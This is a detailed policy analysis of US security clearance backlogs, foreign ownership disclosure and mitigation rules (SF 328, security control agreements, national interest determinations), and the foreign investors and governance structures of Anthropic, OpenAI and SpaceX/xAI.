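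The backlog is growing again. The Performance Accountability Council's main report shows about 121,000 pending investigations in the third quarter, up from 101,000 in the second, but the Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the total at more than 152,000, up from 98,000 in January. The larger figure may include follow-up investigations of vetting alerts, which tripled to 27,000 in one quarter. Requests from the military and other agencies also rose. A lab planning for 2027 should allow at least eight months for a Top Secret clearance, and longer for anyone with complicated foreign ties.

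### An illustrative example: 150 cleared engineers

Suppose a lab of 4,000 people wants 150 engineers with Top Secret clearances. Every percentage in this example is an assumption, not an estimate for any real lab.

| Step | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers with suitable skills | 40% of staff | 1,600 |
| US citizens among them | 55% | 880 |
| Citizens willing to go through vetting and work in secure rooms | 40% | 352 |
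| Nominations needed to end up with 150 | 15% withdraw, resign or fail | 177 |

The lab would have to nominate half of its willing citizens. If only 35% of its technical staff were citizens, the willing pool would shrink to 224, and the lab would need nearly four in five of them. Willingness matters as much as citizenship, because a researcher who can earn the same salary without giving up her phone at the door may see little reason to volunteer.

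If the lab nominates everyone on the same day and each case takes the average 243 days, it loses about 100 person-years of classified work before the team is ready. The engineers can do unclassified work while they wait, so not all of that time is wasted, and interim clearances would reduce the loss further.

Turnover is a lasting problem. If 20% of the 150-person team leaves classified work each year, the lab has to replace 30 people, which takes about 35 nominations. With an eight-month wait for each replacement, about 20 seats would be empty at any time. Interim clearances within a month would cut that to two or three. The lab could also nominate replacements early, but the ban on building up a reserve of cleared staff limits how much it can do this.

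The example assumes that the lab already has its own clearance. If it doesn't, none of its staff can access classified information until it does. Staff who need that information to prepare a bid can go through vetting while the lab's clearance is pending, but a bid would hardly justify clearing 150 people. The lab can clear that many only if its contracts include enough classified work for all of them.

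### What the labs have done so far

OpenAI promised cleared engineers for the Pentagon, and Anthropic told a court about its cleared employees, but neither gave a headcount when doing so. It is also unclear how many of them work at military sites and how many help from the labs' own offices.

More is known about the labs' hiring from intelligence agencies, though they do this mainly to protect themselves from spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen,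 twice deputy director of the CIA.

Such hires can also help with classified work. A recruit with a current clearance knows how to run a secure office and doesn't need a new investigation if the old one was thorough enough. Transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days. But the lab still has to clear some of its own engineers, because a former counterintelligence officer doesn't have the skills to fix a training run, and the lab's own vetting, however strict, doesn't replace a clearance.

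### Whether a small cleared team is enough

Labs have reason to clear only a small team, because most of the work on a model needs no classified information. A few dozen cleared engineers can maintain the military's copy and report its faults to the main lab as unclassified test cases. The rules also require labs to keep nominations for clearance to a minimum.

The opposing view is that the people who trained the model understand it best. A deployment team might see that the model misreads one kind of sensor report without knowing whether the cause is the training data, the reward signal or how the model handles long documents. Some faults may also be impossible to reproduce in an unclassified test case. As government work becomes more important to the lab, more of its research decisions will depend on such problems.

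That argument is right about expertise, but government influence over training does not by itself mean that all core researchers need clearances. A customer can influence training without giving anyone access to classified information. For example, The Intercept reported that the Pentagon requested a model that would rarely refuse. Researchers could train such a model from an unclassified specification without a clearance, though they might object to the request.

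A small cleared team is no longer enough when classified material enters the main training run, such as classified documents in the training data or a reward signal that cleared staff derive from secret test results. Everyone who can read the resulting weights or training logs might then need a clearance, including the engineers who maintain the cluster. Non-citizens would have to leave that work, apart from the few who could get a Limited Access Authorization. A lab with many foreign researchers therefore has a strong reason to keep classified data out of its main models, even if the data would improve them.

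Between these two cases, a lab could clear one or two senior people from each core team, such as pretraining, reinforcement learning, safety and infrastructure. They could diagnose faults on the classified side and decide what to change in the next commercial model. This might take ten or twenty people beyond the deployment team, and it would work only if enough senior researchers are citizens. The cleared researchers would need clear guidance on what they may tell their colleagues, because even asking them to make the model better at recognising one type of radar could reveal what the military is looking for. Outside specialists could fill some gaps as cleared consultants, but they can see classified material only on the lab's premises or during authorised visits.

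How many cleared staff a lab needs depends on whether it uses any classified data or test results to train its next general model, and on who decides what can be used.

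## Choosing a mitigation for foreign ownership, control or influence

A lab cannot get a facility clearance while a foreign interest has unmitigated power over it, even if plenty of its staff could be cleared. The choice of mitigation instrument affects what large foreign investors have to give up and which classified work the lab can take on. The lab can propose an instrument, but DCSA decides whether it is enough.

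### What the lab has to disclose

A company that wants a clearance answers nine yes-or-no questions on Standard Form 328 and supplies documents for every yes. The thresholds below come from the form's May 2025 edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The government's forms library lists a February 2026 revision as current (GSA, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests*, 2026), so a lab should check the thresholds against that revision before filing.

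| Question | What requires a "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1. Foreign shareholders | 5% or more of any class of stock, or of total capital commitment, held directly or indirectly |
| 2. Stakes in foreign companies | 10% or more |
| 3. Foreign directors or managers | Any |
| 4. Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Any, even if nobody has used it |
| 5. Contracts and other arrangements with foreign persons | Any, including grants and side letters |
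| 6. Debts and obligations to foreign persons | Any |
| 7. Foreign revenue in the last fiscal year | 5% or more of revenue or net income from one foreign person, or 15% or more from all of them together |
| 8. Managers who also work for foreign persons | Any position, consultancy or representation |
| 9. Anything else | Any other foreign influence that could expose government information or harm government contracts |

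This form uses CFIUS's definition of "foreign person", which is broader than the one in export law. It includes a US company under foreign control and a director with a green card. The lab has to state the director's immigration status.

The 5% threshold in the shareholding question applies to each class of stock, so the lab must disclose a fund that buys 6% of one series of preferred shares even if the fund owns less than 1% of the whole lab. The lab must also identify investors from the same foreign country whose stakes add up to 5%.

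Question 5 has no minimum threshold. It covers arrangements including visa sponsorships, technology-sharing agreements, resellers and service providers, so a lab that sponsors one researcher's visa has to answer yes. The lab does not have to ask every customer's nationality, and if it has many small agreements unrelated to defence, it can summarise them by country. But it must name every foreign supplier it uses on US government contracts, and every foreign firm that provides services such as recruiting, IT or technical know-how. The official estimate for completing the whole form is 100 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with industry's complaint that this one question takes months.

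A lab with customers around the world will probably have to answer yes on revenue too. The 2025 edition halved the threshold for combined foreign revenue from 30% to 15%, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). Ordinary subscriptions from abroad could exceed that even if the lab has no large foreign customer. When a lab borrows to build data centres, a loan from a US lender counts as foreign if a foreign person controls the lender. The lab must also disclose any terms that would let a foreign lender convert debt into shares or take over operations after a default.

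The form still covers the parent's investors when the classified work is in a subsidiary. DCSA's *Mitigation Process* requires the highest US parent without a clearance to submit a consolidated form for all the US companies above the cleared one. The company can lose its clearance over an incomplete answer, and knowingly giving a false one is a crime.

### How DCSA weighs the answers

A "yes" on the form only gives DCSA a reason to look further. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide the company's affairs in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm classified work. DCSA counts power the foreign interest could use in future as well as power it is using now. FOCI does not begin at a set percentage of ownership.

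DCSA weighs several factors together. Some concern the foreign country, such as its record of spying on American government or commercial targets and its security agreements with the United States. Others concern the ownership, including the size of the stake at each level of the corporate chain and whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of it. DCSA also considers the company's record of obeying US law, any past penalties for transferring technology without permission, and the sensitivity of the information it would handle.

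The regulations don't assign weights to these factors, so the outcome is hard to predict. A Canadian pension fund and a state-owned fund from a country known for espionage could hold identical stakes in a lab, and DCSA could reasonably ask for much more mitigation in the second case. An investor's good behaviour may not help much if the concern is what its government could make it do.

If the foreign influence does not come from ownership, the lab may be able to address it without the ownership instruments. It could change or end a contract, repay a loan, reduce its dependence on a foreign customer or physically separate the unit that does classified work. These measures may be enough for a lab whose main foreign tie is a large cloud or data-centre deal, if the deal does not come with shares or a board seat.

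### The five instruments

For foreign ownership there are five standard instruments, listed here from lightest to heaviest. DCSA can also combine them.

| Instrument | When it may be enough | What the foreign holder keeps | Independent people on the board | Limits on the company's classified access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The holder lacks the votes to elect a director and has no right to a seat | All its ordinary shareholder rights | None required | None |
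| Security control agreement | The holder has a right to board representation but not effective control | Its votes and board representation | At least one outside director | None |
| Special security agreement | The holder effectively owns or controls the company | Its votes and a minority of the board | Outside directors, who must outnumber the holder's own directors | The most sensitive categories require a national interest determination |
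| Proxy agreement | As for a special security agreement | Its financial interest and, if agreed, a veto over a few major transactions | Proxy holders, who cast its votes | None |
| Voting trust | As for a special security agreement | The same as under a proxy agreement, but without legal title to the shares | Trustees, who hold the shares and cast the votes | None |

A board resolution does not change the foreign investor's rights. The directors name the foreign shareholder, describe its shares and certify that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not receive it and can be denied access to it. They certify every year that the resolution still works. A board resolution might be enough for a fund that owns 7% of a lab and has no right to choose a director.

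If the investor has a right to a board seat, the lab will probably need a security control agreement. One outside director is the legal minimum, but companies often have more. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014) reported an average of two in 2011. 2023 slides published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, describe the outside directors' role as balancing the investor's directors.

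Neither a resolution nor a security control agreement limits the company's access, but the agreement requires a permanent security committee, a technology control plan and a yearly compliance report to DCSA. A lab could avoid all three if its investor is willing to give up its board seat. In most funding rounds, this is probably the most useful concession a lab can ask for, and a fund that mainly wants a financial return loses little by making it. But if a side letter still gives the fund a say in who runs the lab, the lab has to disclose it, and DCSA is unlikely to accept a resolution alone.

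A special security agreement is for a company that a foreign interest effectively owns or controls, whether or not it holds a majority of the shares. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains that the owner can still take part in running the business, while outside directors monitor its decisions. But the government must make a separate decision before the company can see Top Secret and other specially protected information.

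A proxy agreement removes that restriction by taking the owner out of the business almost entirely. The owner has no representatives on the board, and cleared US citizens vote its shares without needing its instructions. The agreement may still require the owner's consent to a merger, a sale of most of the assets, a pledge of the company's property, dissolution or bankruptcy. The company must also be financed and organised to survive independently of the owner. That could be a serious obstacle for a US AI subsidiary that depends on its foreign parent for models and computing power.

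A voting trust works in nearly the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares. Owners have little reason to choose it, because giving up title does not get the company any more access. Those incentives have not changed since 2011, when the Department's figures included 16 companies under special security agreements, nine under proxy agreements and none under voting trusts.

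The main US frontier labs have no foreign majority owner, so they will normally choose between a board resolution and a security control agreement, unless a foreign investor has unusual rights. The stricter instruments matter more for a foreign-owned lab that wants US classified work, or for a US lab that accepts a controlling foreign investor.

A company that cannot or will not accept any mitigation instrument may still get a limited clearance for a single contract. Normally the United States must have an industrial security agreement with the investor's country. If a foreign government owns or controls the company, the limited clearance cannot cover the most sensitive categories of information.

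### National interest determinations

A company under a special security agreement needs a national interest determination before it can use "proscribed information". This determination is a government decision that giving the company access is consistent with US national security interests, despite the foreign control. Proscribed information covers Top Secret information, special access programmes, sensitive compartmented information, communications security material and Restricted Data, which mainly concerns nuclear weapons. The company does not need a determination for Secret information outside these categories.

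DCSA handles the determination, but it needs agreement from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for access to compartmented intelligence, from the Energy Department for Restricted Data and from the National Security Agency for communications security material. A lab under a special security agreement might therefore be allowed to work on a Top Secret logistics tool while it waits for permission to help intelligence analysts.

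When the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the NISP, revised its directive, industry commenters strongly recommended abolishing these determinations or at least presuming approval for companies with good records. ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) rejected both ideas but made the process faster. DCSA now makes the determination while it assesses the company for clearance, and other agencies have 30 days to give their view. The company can start on each category as soon as that category is approved.

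The determination usually remains valid when a contract is renewed, so the delay need not recur. But DCSA must reconsider the company's access if the foreign ownership changes materially, if new threat information appears or if the company's security record falls below satisfactory. If a lab raises money every few months, each round could trigger such a review.

A 2018 statute exempts some companies with owners in close allied countries, including the United Kingdom, from needing a determination. Gulf owners do not qualify, which is one reason British defence companies are a poor guide to how easily a Gulf-controlled company could do the same work.

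### Outside directors and the security committee

Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must be US citizens living in the United States and hold clearances at the same level as the company's. A new appointee must also have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA may object to someone who sits on too many other boards.

These requirements could make suitable people hard to find. An experienced AI researcher may well have worked for the lab, invested in it or advised one of its affiliates. A lab cannot give the job to a retired general who is already on its board, because serving as an ordinary director counts as previous involvement. The most likely candidates are former officials who know security well but may know little about training AI models. They would need to learn enough to recognise when an apparently commercial decision affects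 classified work.

According to DCSA's archived page *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, these directors' duties are to enforce the mitigation agreement, make sure that officers and employees follow it, and attend quarterly meetings of the board and its security committee. They are supposed to act in the company's best interests, but in a way consistent with US national security.

The government security committee is a permanent committee of the board, required under every instrument except a board resolution. It normally consists of the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with any cleared company officers who sit on the board. The foreign investor's representatives cannot be members. The committee's chair must agree before management appoints or replaces the facility security officer, who advises the committee and works under its authority.

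The U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* describes the committee as overseeing export-controlled matters as well as classified information. If the government decided that a lab's weights or training methods were export-controlled, the committee could help protect technology that the lab uses in ordinary commercial products.

Each year the chair sends DCSA a report on how the company has carried out the agreement, including any breaches, even accidental ones. DCSA also meets with the committee at least once a year to discuss what has gone wrong and whether the controls need changing.

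### Plans for people, networks and shared services

A mitigation agreement usually comes with supplementary plans, and DCSA does not treat the mitigation as final until it has approved the plans it requires.

The technology control plan sets out how the company will keep non-citizen employees and visitors from accessing information they are not authorised to see. It can involve special badges, escorts, separate work areas and security training. The plan might affect a handful of foreign engineers at a traditional defence company, but it could affect a large share of the research staff at an AI lab. The lab's plan would also have to cover permissions on code repositories, computing clusters and model weights, as well as access to rooms.

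An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from those of the foreign investor and its affiliates. It includes a diagram showing what the networks share and what the investor cannot reach, and covers matters such as firewalls, remote administration and email servers. The plan is straightforward if the investor is a fund that only reads quarterly accounts, but much harder if an affiliate also runs data centres where the lab trains or serves its models.

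That kind of relationship would also need an affiliated operations plan, which covers services the company and the foreign investor provide to each other. These can be commercial or administrative, so a computing contract and a shared payroll system would both count. A facilities location plan covers offices close to the investor's. The company generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent or an affiliate.

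A lab should settle these plans before it signs the commercial deal. If it moves its training runs into an investor's data centre and then learns that DCSA wants the networks separated, it may have to pay for the same computing capacity twice.

### GlobalFoundries and BAE Systems

GlobalFoundries is the closest precedent for Gulf investment in a technology that the Pentagon depends on. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, is the chipmaker's majority owner. In 2015, after CFIUS allowed the sale, the company took over IBM's chip-making business, including factories that supplied secure chips for American defence and intelligence systems. In 2023 the Pentagon awarded GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract for securely made chips, worth up to $3.1 billion.

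A Gulf government's majority stake therefore does not automatically bar a company from sensitive defence work. With that much foreign ownership, any cleared company in the group would normally need a special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust. But the Pentagon had an unusually strong reason to find a solution, because IBM was its only trusted source of the most advanced chips and wanted to leave the business. No AI lab has that much leverage now, since several compete to supply models for classified networks.

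A chip factory is also easier to divide than an AI lab, because it can assign secure production to particular buildings and staff.

BAE Systems, Inc. shows that a foreign-owned company under a special security agreement can be one of the Pentagon's biggest suppliers and buy sensitive businesses. It is the American arm of Britain's largest defence company, which owns all of it, but outside directors must outnumber the parent's representatives on its board. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) lists BAE's $5.5 billion purchase of Ball Aerospace among the law firm's past matters, along with a combined $2 billion purchase of military GPS and radio businesses.

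BAE has had decades to build separate management and networks, and its owner is from one of America's closest allies. A new lab under Gulf control would have neither advantage. BAE's experience still shows labs that a special security agreement can support a large classified business if the American company has its own leadership, staff and systems, rather than just a small compliance office under a foreign parent.

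### What audits have found

The evidence that mitigation works is weaker than these precedents might suggest. In 2005 GAO audited DCSA's predecessor and concluded that the Defense Department could not ensure its oversight of contractors under foreign influence was sufficient. The agency was not systematically collecting information on contractors' foreign dealings or analysing how well its protective measures worked. Some contractors took months to report foreign transactions, and one foreign-owned contractor appeared to have had access to classified information for at least six months before any mitigation was in place.

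That audit is more than 20 years old, and DCSA now has specialist FOCI staff at its headquarters and an online reporting system. But the agency still depends heavily on companies to report their own foreign ties and breaches, and its backlog of security reviews is another reason for caution.

There are also no good public figures on how often classified information reaches a foreign owner under each instrument. The survival of companies such as BAE shows that the government finds the arrangements tolerable, but their record would not include undetected leaks. Anyone judging a lab's mitigation should ask to see the security committee's latest annual report, because the signed agreement alone is weak evidence that anyone follows it.

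### Timing and CFIUS

According to DCSA, if it sees FOCI in an application, a headquarters official contacts the company within a week about any missing documents. Within 30 days of receiving everything, DCSA tells the company whether it needs mitigation. Negotiating and approving the mitigation can take far longer. FOCI reviews often take 40 weeks or more, according to public comments summarised in Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner*. A company can submit its proposed mitigation plan at any point, so a lab with obvious foreign ties should do so without waiting for DCSA to ask.

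An applicant has no access to classified information until DCSA is satisfied with its mitigation. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep working while it negotiates in good faith, if there is no sign that classified information is at risk, although DCSA may invalidate its clearance in the meantime. A lab that wants both classified contracts and a big foreign investor therefore has some reason to get its clearance first. When a cleared lab reports merger or takeover talks with a foreign buyer, it has to include a mitigation plan.

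If CFIUS is reviewing the same investment, the two processes run in parallel. CFIUS has statutory deadlines, normally 45 days for a review and another 45 if it opens an investigation. DCSA has no matching deadline. A lab could close a CFIUS-approved deal and then wait months for a FOCI mitigation agreement, so the investment contract should specify what happens to the investor's board seat and information rights in the meantime.

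DCSA may recommend a full CFIUS investigation if the parties cannot agree with it on the main terms of a mitigation plan, or if the company has failed to report as required. A small cleared subsidiary could therefore delay the whole deal, even if the investor has no interest in the lab's classified work.

Some concessions help with both reviews. If a minority investor gives up its board seat and its access to non-public technical information, CFIUS is less likely to be concerned, and it is more plausible that DCSA will accept a simple board resolution as mitigation. But conditions agreed with CFIUS may not satisfy DCSA, which also considers the lab's existing foreign loans, customers and shareholders.

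### The extension to unclassified contracts

Labs that avoid classified work may soon have to file the SF 328 too. Section 847 of the 2020 defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to extend FOCI disclosure and mitigation to larger contracts, whether or not they involve classified information. The Pentagon did not propose the contracting rule until 7 May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Comments closed on 6 July. As of early December there appears to be no final rule, although Squire Patton Boggs had expected one by the end of the year.

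The proposal would require contractors and subcontractors at every level with Defense Department contracts worth more than $5 million to disclose their beneficial owners and foreign ties to DCSA. A contracting officer could not award or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's online system listed the company as eligible. If DCSA identified a risk that could be mitigated, the company would have to agree to the mitigation when it received the contract and put it in place within 90 days. If a later change might put the company under foreign influence, it would have three business days to report the details.

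For companies without clearances, the proposed test is broader than the ordinary one. It covers foreign power over a company that might endanger national security or compromise "sensitive data, systems, or processes", even if no classified information is involved. The proposal does not specify which mitigations would suit such companies. Requiring a full security committee for a lab that supplies an unclassified chatbot would seem excessive, but the proposal does not rule it out.

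Many AI contracts might qualify for an exemption for commercial products and services. The exemption does not apply if a senior Pentagon official decides that a contract poses a security risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. The Pentagon has not yet named that official. A general-purpose model that handles military personnel records or helps to write software for weapons could easily qualify as sensitive, so a lab should not rely on the exemption just because it also sells the model to the public.

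How the rule would affect "other transactions" is also unclear. The Pentagon often uses these flexible agreements for prototypes, and OpenAI's 2025 award was one of them. Some commenters argued that the eligibility check is incompatible with these agreements, which are meant to bring in non-traditional suppliers quickly.

DCSA's capacity may be the biggest practical problem. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the agency's yearly FOCI caseload would rise from roughly 2,000 to an estimated 41,000. The Pentagon's estimate of 37,740 affected companies relies on rough assumptions about how many bidders and subcontractors each contract has, so the real number could be quite different. But even half as many would overwhelm an agency that already takes most of a year to complete some reviews. CODSIA (2026), a council of defence-industry associations, asked the Pentagon to expand DCSA's capacity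 first, test the process in a pilot and introduce it in phases.

Congress may widen the rule before it takes effect. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill would lower the threshold from $5 million to $500,000. The bill was awaiting action by the full Senate when Covington described it in July. With the lower threshold, a lab might have to disclose its foreign investors, lenders and customers to DCSA even for a modest pilot project, unless the commercial exemption applied.

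## Assessing Gulf and other foreign money in the frontier labs

The main foreign investors in the frontier labs are state funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, along with the Japanese group SoftBank. As far as the public record shows, all of them hold minority stakes without board seats, which DCSA can usually mitigate with a board resolution. It is harder to assess how much influence they have by other means, such as the prospect of further investment or control over a data centre's electricity.

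### Who has invested

Most of Anthropic's Gulf and Singaporean money arrived in three private funding rounds. The company raised $13 billion in September 2025 (Series F), $30 billion in February 2026 (Series G) and $65 billion in May 2026 (Series H). GIC, one of Singapore's two big state investors, led Series G with the American fund Coatue at a valuation of $380 billion (GIC, 2026). According to Zawya, a Middle Eastern business news site, the Qatar Investment Authority joined all three rounds, and the last valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The Dubai developer Damac Properties was among the early investors, according to *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (Rahman, 2026).

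The table adds OpenAI and xAI, whose entries come from announcements by the companies and their investors.

| Lab | Foreign investor | Investment on the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | Series F, G and H |
| Anthropic | Temasek (Singapore) | Series H |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | Series F, G and H |
| Anthropic | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Series G and H |
| Anthropic | TSMC Partners (Taiwan) | Non-voting shares, November 2026 |
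| OpenAI | SoftBank (Japan) | About 13%, by SoftBank's own estimate in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Rounds in October 2024 and March 2026 |
| SpaceX/xAI | Qatar Investment Authority and MGX | xAI's $20 billion Series E, January 2026 |
| SpaceX/xAI | Humain (Saudi state-owned AI company) | $3 billion in xAI, later converted into SpaceX shares |

Most of these investors have not disclosed what they paid or what percentage they own. None has disclosed a board seat, an observer seat (the right to attend board meetings without voting) or special rights to information. That is weak evidence that they have no such rights, because private companies rarely publish the side letters that can grant them.

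The size of the rounds limits how large the Anthropic stakes can be. At the Series H valuation, 5% of the company would have cost about $48 billion, or three-quarters of the round. A fund that bought a tenth of each of Series G and Series H would have owned about 1.4% before the company listed its shares. A single fund could have built up 5% over several rounds, but this seems unlikely because so many large investors shared each one.

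Investors from the same country are more likely to reach that threshold together. GIC named itself and Temasek, both owned by the Singaporean state, among the significant Series H investors. On the disclosure form, Anthropic would have to add their stakes together, and do the same for MGX, Damac and any other Emirati holders. These may include a company linked to Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund that controls GlobalFoundries. That company bought nearly $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

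### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026) described the listing as the largest stock market debut in history. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock that separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
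|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

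The trust consists of financially disinterested trustees and was set up to keep Anthropic to its public-benefit purpose. According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. The founders' single Class F share is enough to decide those three seats, so a Gulf fund could buy every Class A share and still not be able to elect a director against the founders' wishes. The hypothetical fund with 1.4% of the company would have roughly 1% of the general vote and no vote on the trust's four seats.

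This structure protects Anthropic well against an outside investor, but it makes the citizenship of the founders and trustees much more important. The CFIUS regulations, in eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, list board representation, contractual arrangements and "a special share" among the ways to control a company. The Class F and Class T shares both fit the description of a special share. A founder who is not a US citizen would count as a foreign interest in DCSA's review and would have a say in how the majority block votes. DCSA would want to know whether the founders' company decides by majority or lets any one member block a decision.

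It would need to ask similar questions about the trust, which has five trustee positions, one vacant when Anthropic issued its final prospectus. The existing trustees choose new ones, so an investor cannot buy a position, but a foreign trustee would help select most of the board.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Many employees of an AI lab are foreign nationals, and the 5% disclosure threshold, read literally, could apply to Class E if enough of its holders come from one country. DCSA would probably not worry about thousands of employees with one narrow voting right each, but Anthropic would still have to work out how to report them.

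### Working through the disclosure form

The answers below are an analysis of public information, not a DCSA finding. When DCSA granted Anthropic's Top Secret clearance, it must have been satisfied with the company's foreign ties or with some mitigation of them. Neither DCSA nor Anthropic has published the terms, and Anthropic has since issued the founders' share.

| SF 328 question | Likely answer | Reason |
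|---|---|---|
| 1. Foreign shareholders | Probably yes | Holders from one country count together |
| 2. Stakes in foreign companies | Yes | Anthropic has subsidiaries abroad |
| 3. Foreign directors or managers | Unclear | Depends on citizenship |
| 4. Foreign power over appointments or decisions | Unclear | Depends on the founders, the trustees and any side letters |
| 5. Arrangements with foreign persons | Yes | Customers, suppliers and visa sponsorships all count |
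| 6. Foreign debts | Probably yes | Large bank loans usually include foreign lenders |
| 7. Foreign revenue | Probably yes | Worldwide sales could easily exceed 15% of the total |
| 8. Managers who also work for foreign persons | Unclear | Each manager would have to declare outside positions |
| 9. Any other influence | Possibly | Its chips depend on TSMC, whose affiliate is a shareholder |

Most of these would be ordinary answers for a global technology company. Question 4 is the most likely to change DCSA's view. It also needs the most careful drafting, because the 2025 form requires exact citations to the provisions that give foreign interests their powers, as Squire Patton Boggs explains in *New, More Comprehensive Standard Form (SF) 328*.

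DCSA would probably require at most a board resolution for the Gulf and Singaporean funds. It says a resolution may be enough for a British investor who owns 10% of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. The funds invested in Anthropic probably own less than that and have no more power over the board. If their holdings are small enough, DCSA might not require any mitigation instrument.

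An undisclosed veto could change this. Powers such as a veto over board decisions can require more than the usual instruments for a minority stake, according to the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed an investors' rights agreement with its S-1. Such agreements normally entitle large investors to financial information, a right that usually ends when the company goes public. A reviewer should confirm that this right ended and ask whether any fund has a separate letter.

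### If a Gulf fund gained a board seat

If MGX obtained the right to nominate one Anthropic director, the lab would probably need a security control agreement, which would require at least one outside director. DCSA's example of such an agreement involves a Danish company with a quarter of the votes and a board seat, but the right to the seat matters more than the percentage.

The new directors would be awkward to fit into Anthropic's structure. If the board grew from seven seats to nine to make room for the fund's nominee and an outside director, the trust would need to elect five directors to keep its majority. It could count the outside director as its fifth, but DCSA can object to an outside director, so the trust could no longer freely choose all its directors. If the fund's nominee and the outside director instead took two of the founders' three seats, the founders would lose most of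 their direct representation.

A board seat combined with vetoes over the budget or the choice of chief executive would be more serious. DCSA might decide that the fund effectively controlled the company, which would call for a special security agreement. Anthropic would then need a national interest determination before it could use Top Secret information, even though it already has a Top Secret clearance.

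A board observer hears most of what the directors hear, and CFIUS treats the right to appoint one much like a board seat when it reviews minority investments. A lab that wants to keep a fund passive should offer it only published accounts.

Non-voting stock also needs watching because it can gain votes when sold. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, Zinner reports. Both hold Class N shares, which generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, kept that rule. A Gulf fund that bought a large block from Amazon would therefore acquire votes that Amazon never had. The founders would still outvote the fund, but the purchase could require a new report to DCSA. It would be hard to hide, since US securities law requires public disclosure from anyone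 who passes 5% of a listed company's voting stock.

### OpenAI and SpaceX

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI is larger than any Gulf fund's known stake in a frontier lab. It exceeds the 10% in DCSA's example of a board resolution, but that example depends on whether the investor can appoint a director. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, appoints the operating company's board. If SoftBank has no right to a board seat, a board resolution might still be enough.

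DCSA would also consider SoftBank's other ties to OpenAI. SoftBank is a partner in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre programme, and helps sell OpenAI's products in Japan, so it would appear in several answers on the form. A Japanese investor probably causes less concern than one from a country with weaker security ties to the United States. But if OpenAI came to depend on SoftBank for both money and computing power, SoftBank's lack of a board seat would be less reassuring.

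OpenAI's investors are harder to assess from outside because the company has not listed its shares. Before listing, it would have to name its largest shareholders and describe their voting rights in a public filing.

Elon Musk, an American, controls SpaceX. The company told investors in June 2026 that he would hold about 82.4% of the votes after its public offering. His Class B shares elect a majority of the board, and his combined votes decide the remaining seats. The Gulf investors who gained their stakes through xAI therefore have even less formal influence than those in Anthropic.

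The harder problem at SpaceX is identifying the investors. In February, Democratic senators Warren and Kim (2026) asked the Pentagon whether the company was subject to foreign-ownership mitigation and how many of its shares belonged to investors with ties to China. They relied on press investigations and on testimony from Iqbaljit Kahlon, a SpaceX investor, who said he had routed Chinese money into the company through the Caribbean. In 2021, a Chinese-owned group tried to invest $50 million, but SpaceX cancelled the deal once it became public.

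The senators acknowledged that there was no public information on how much of SpaceX these Chinese investors own or whether they have any say in the company, so the case does not show that they have influence over it. But it does reveal a gap in the disclosure rules. The form requires a company to trace the full ownership chain behind any entity with 5% or more, so a smaller stake bought through a Cayman Islands fund could escape notice. A company could add up the stakes of all its Chinese investors only if it knew who they were. Identifying them is harder when a company is publicly traded, because it cannot vet everyone who buys its shares.

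### Debt, customers and data centres

Lenders can have more influence than shareholders, particularly if a borrower gets into trouble. Anthropic's financing from the American chip company Broadcom shows how this might work. Rijo reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes as rent for its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, rising to 13% during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom is not a foreign interest, but a Gulf-controlled lender with similar terms would be. DCSA would then want to know what the lender could demand after a missed payment, especially if it could take possession of the computers.

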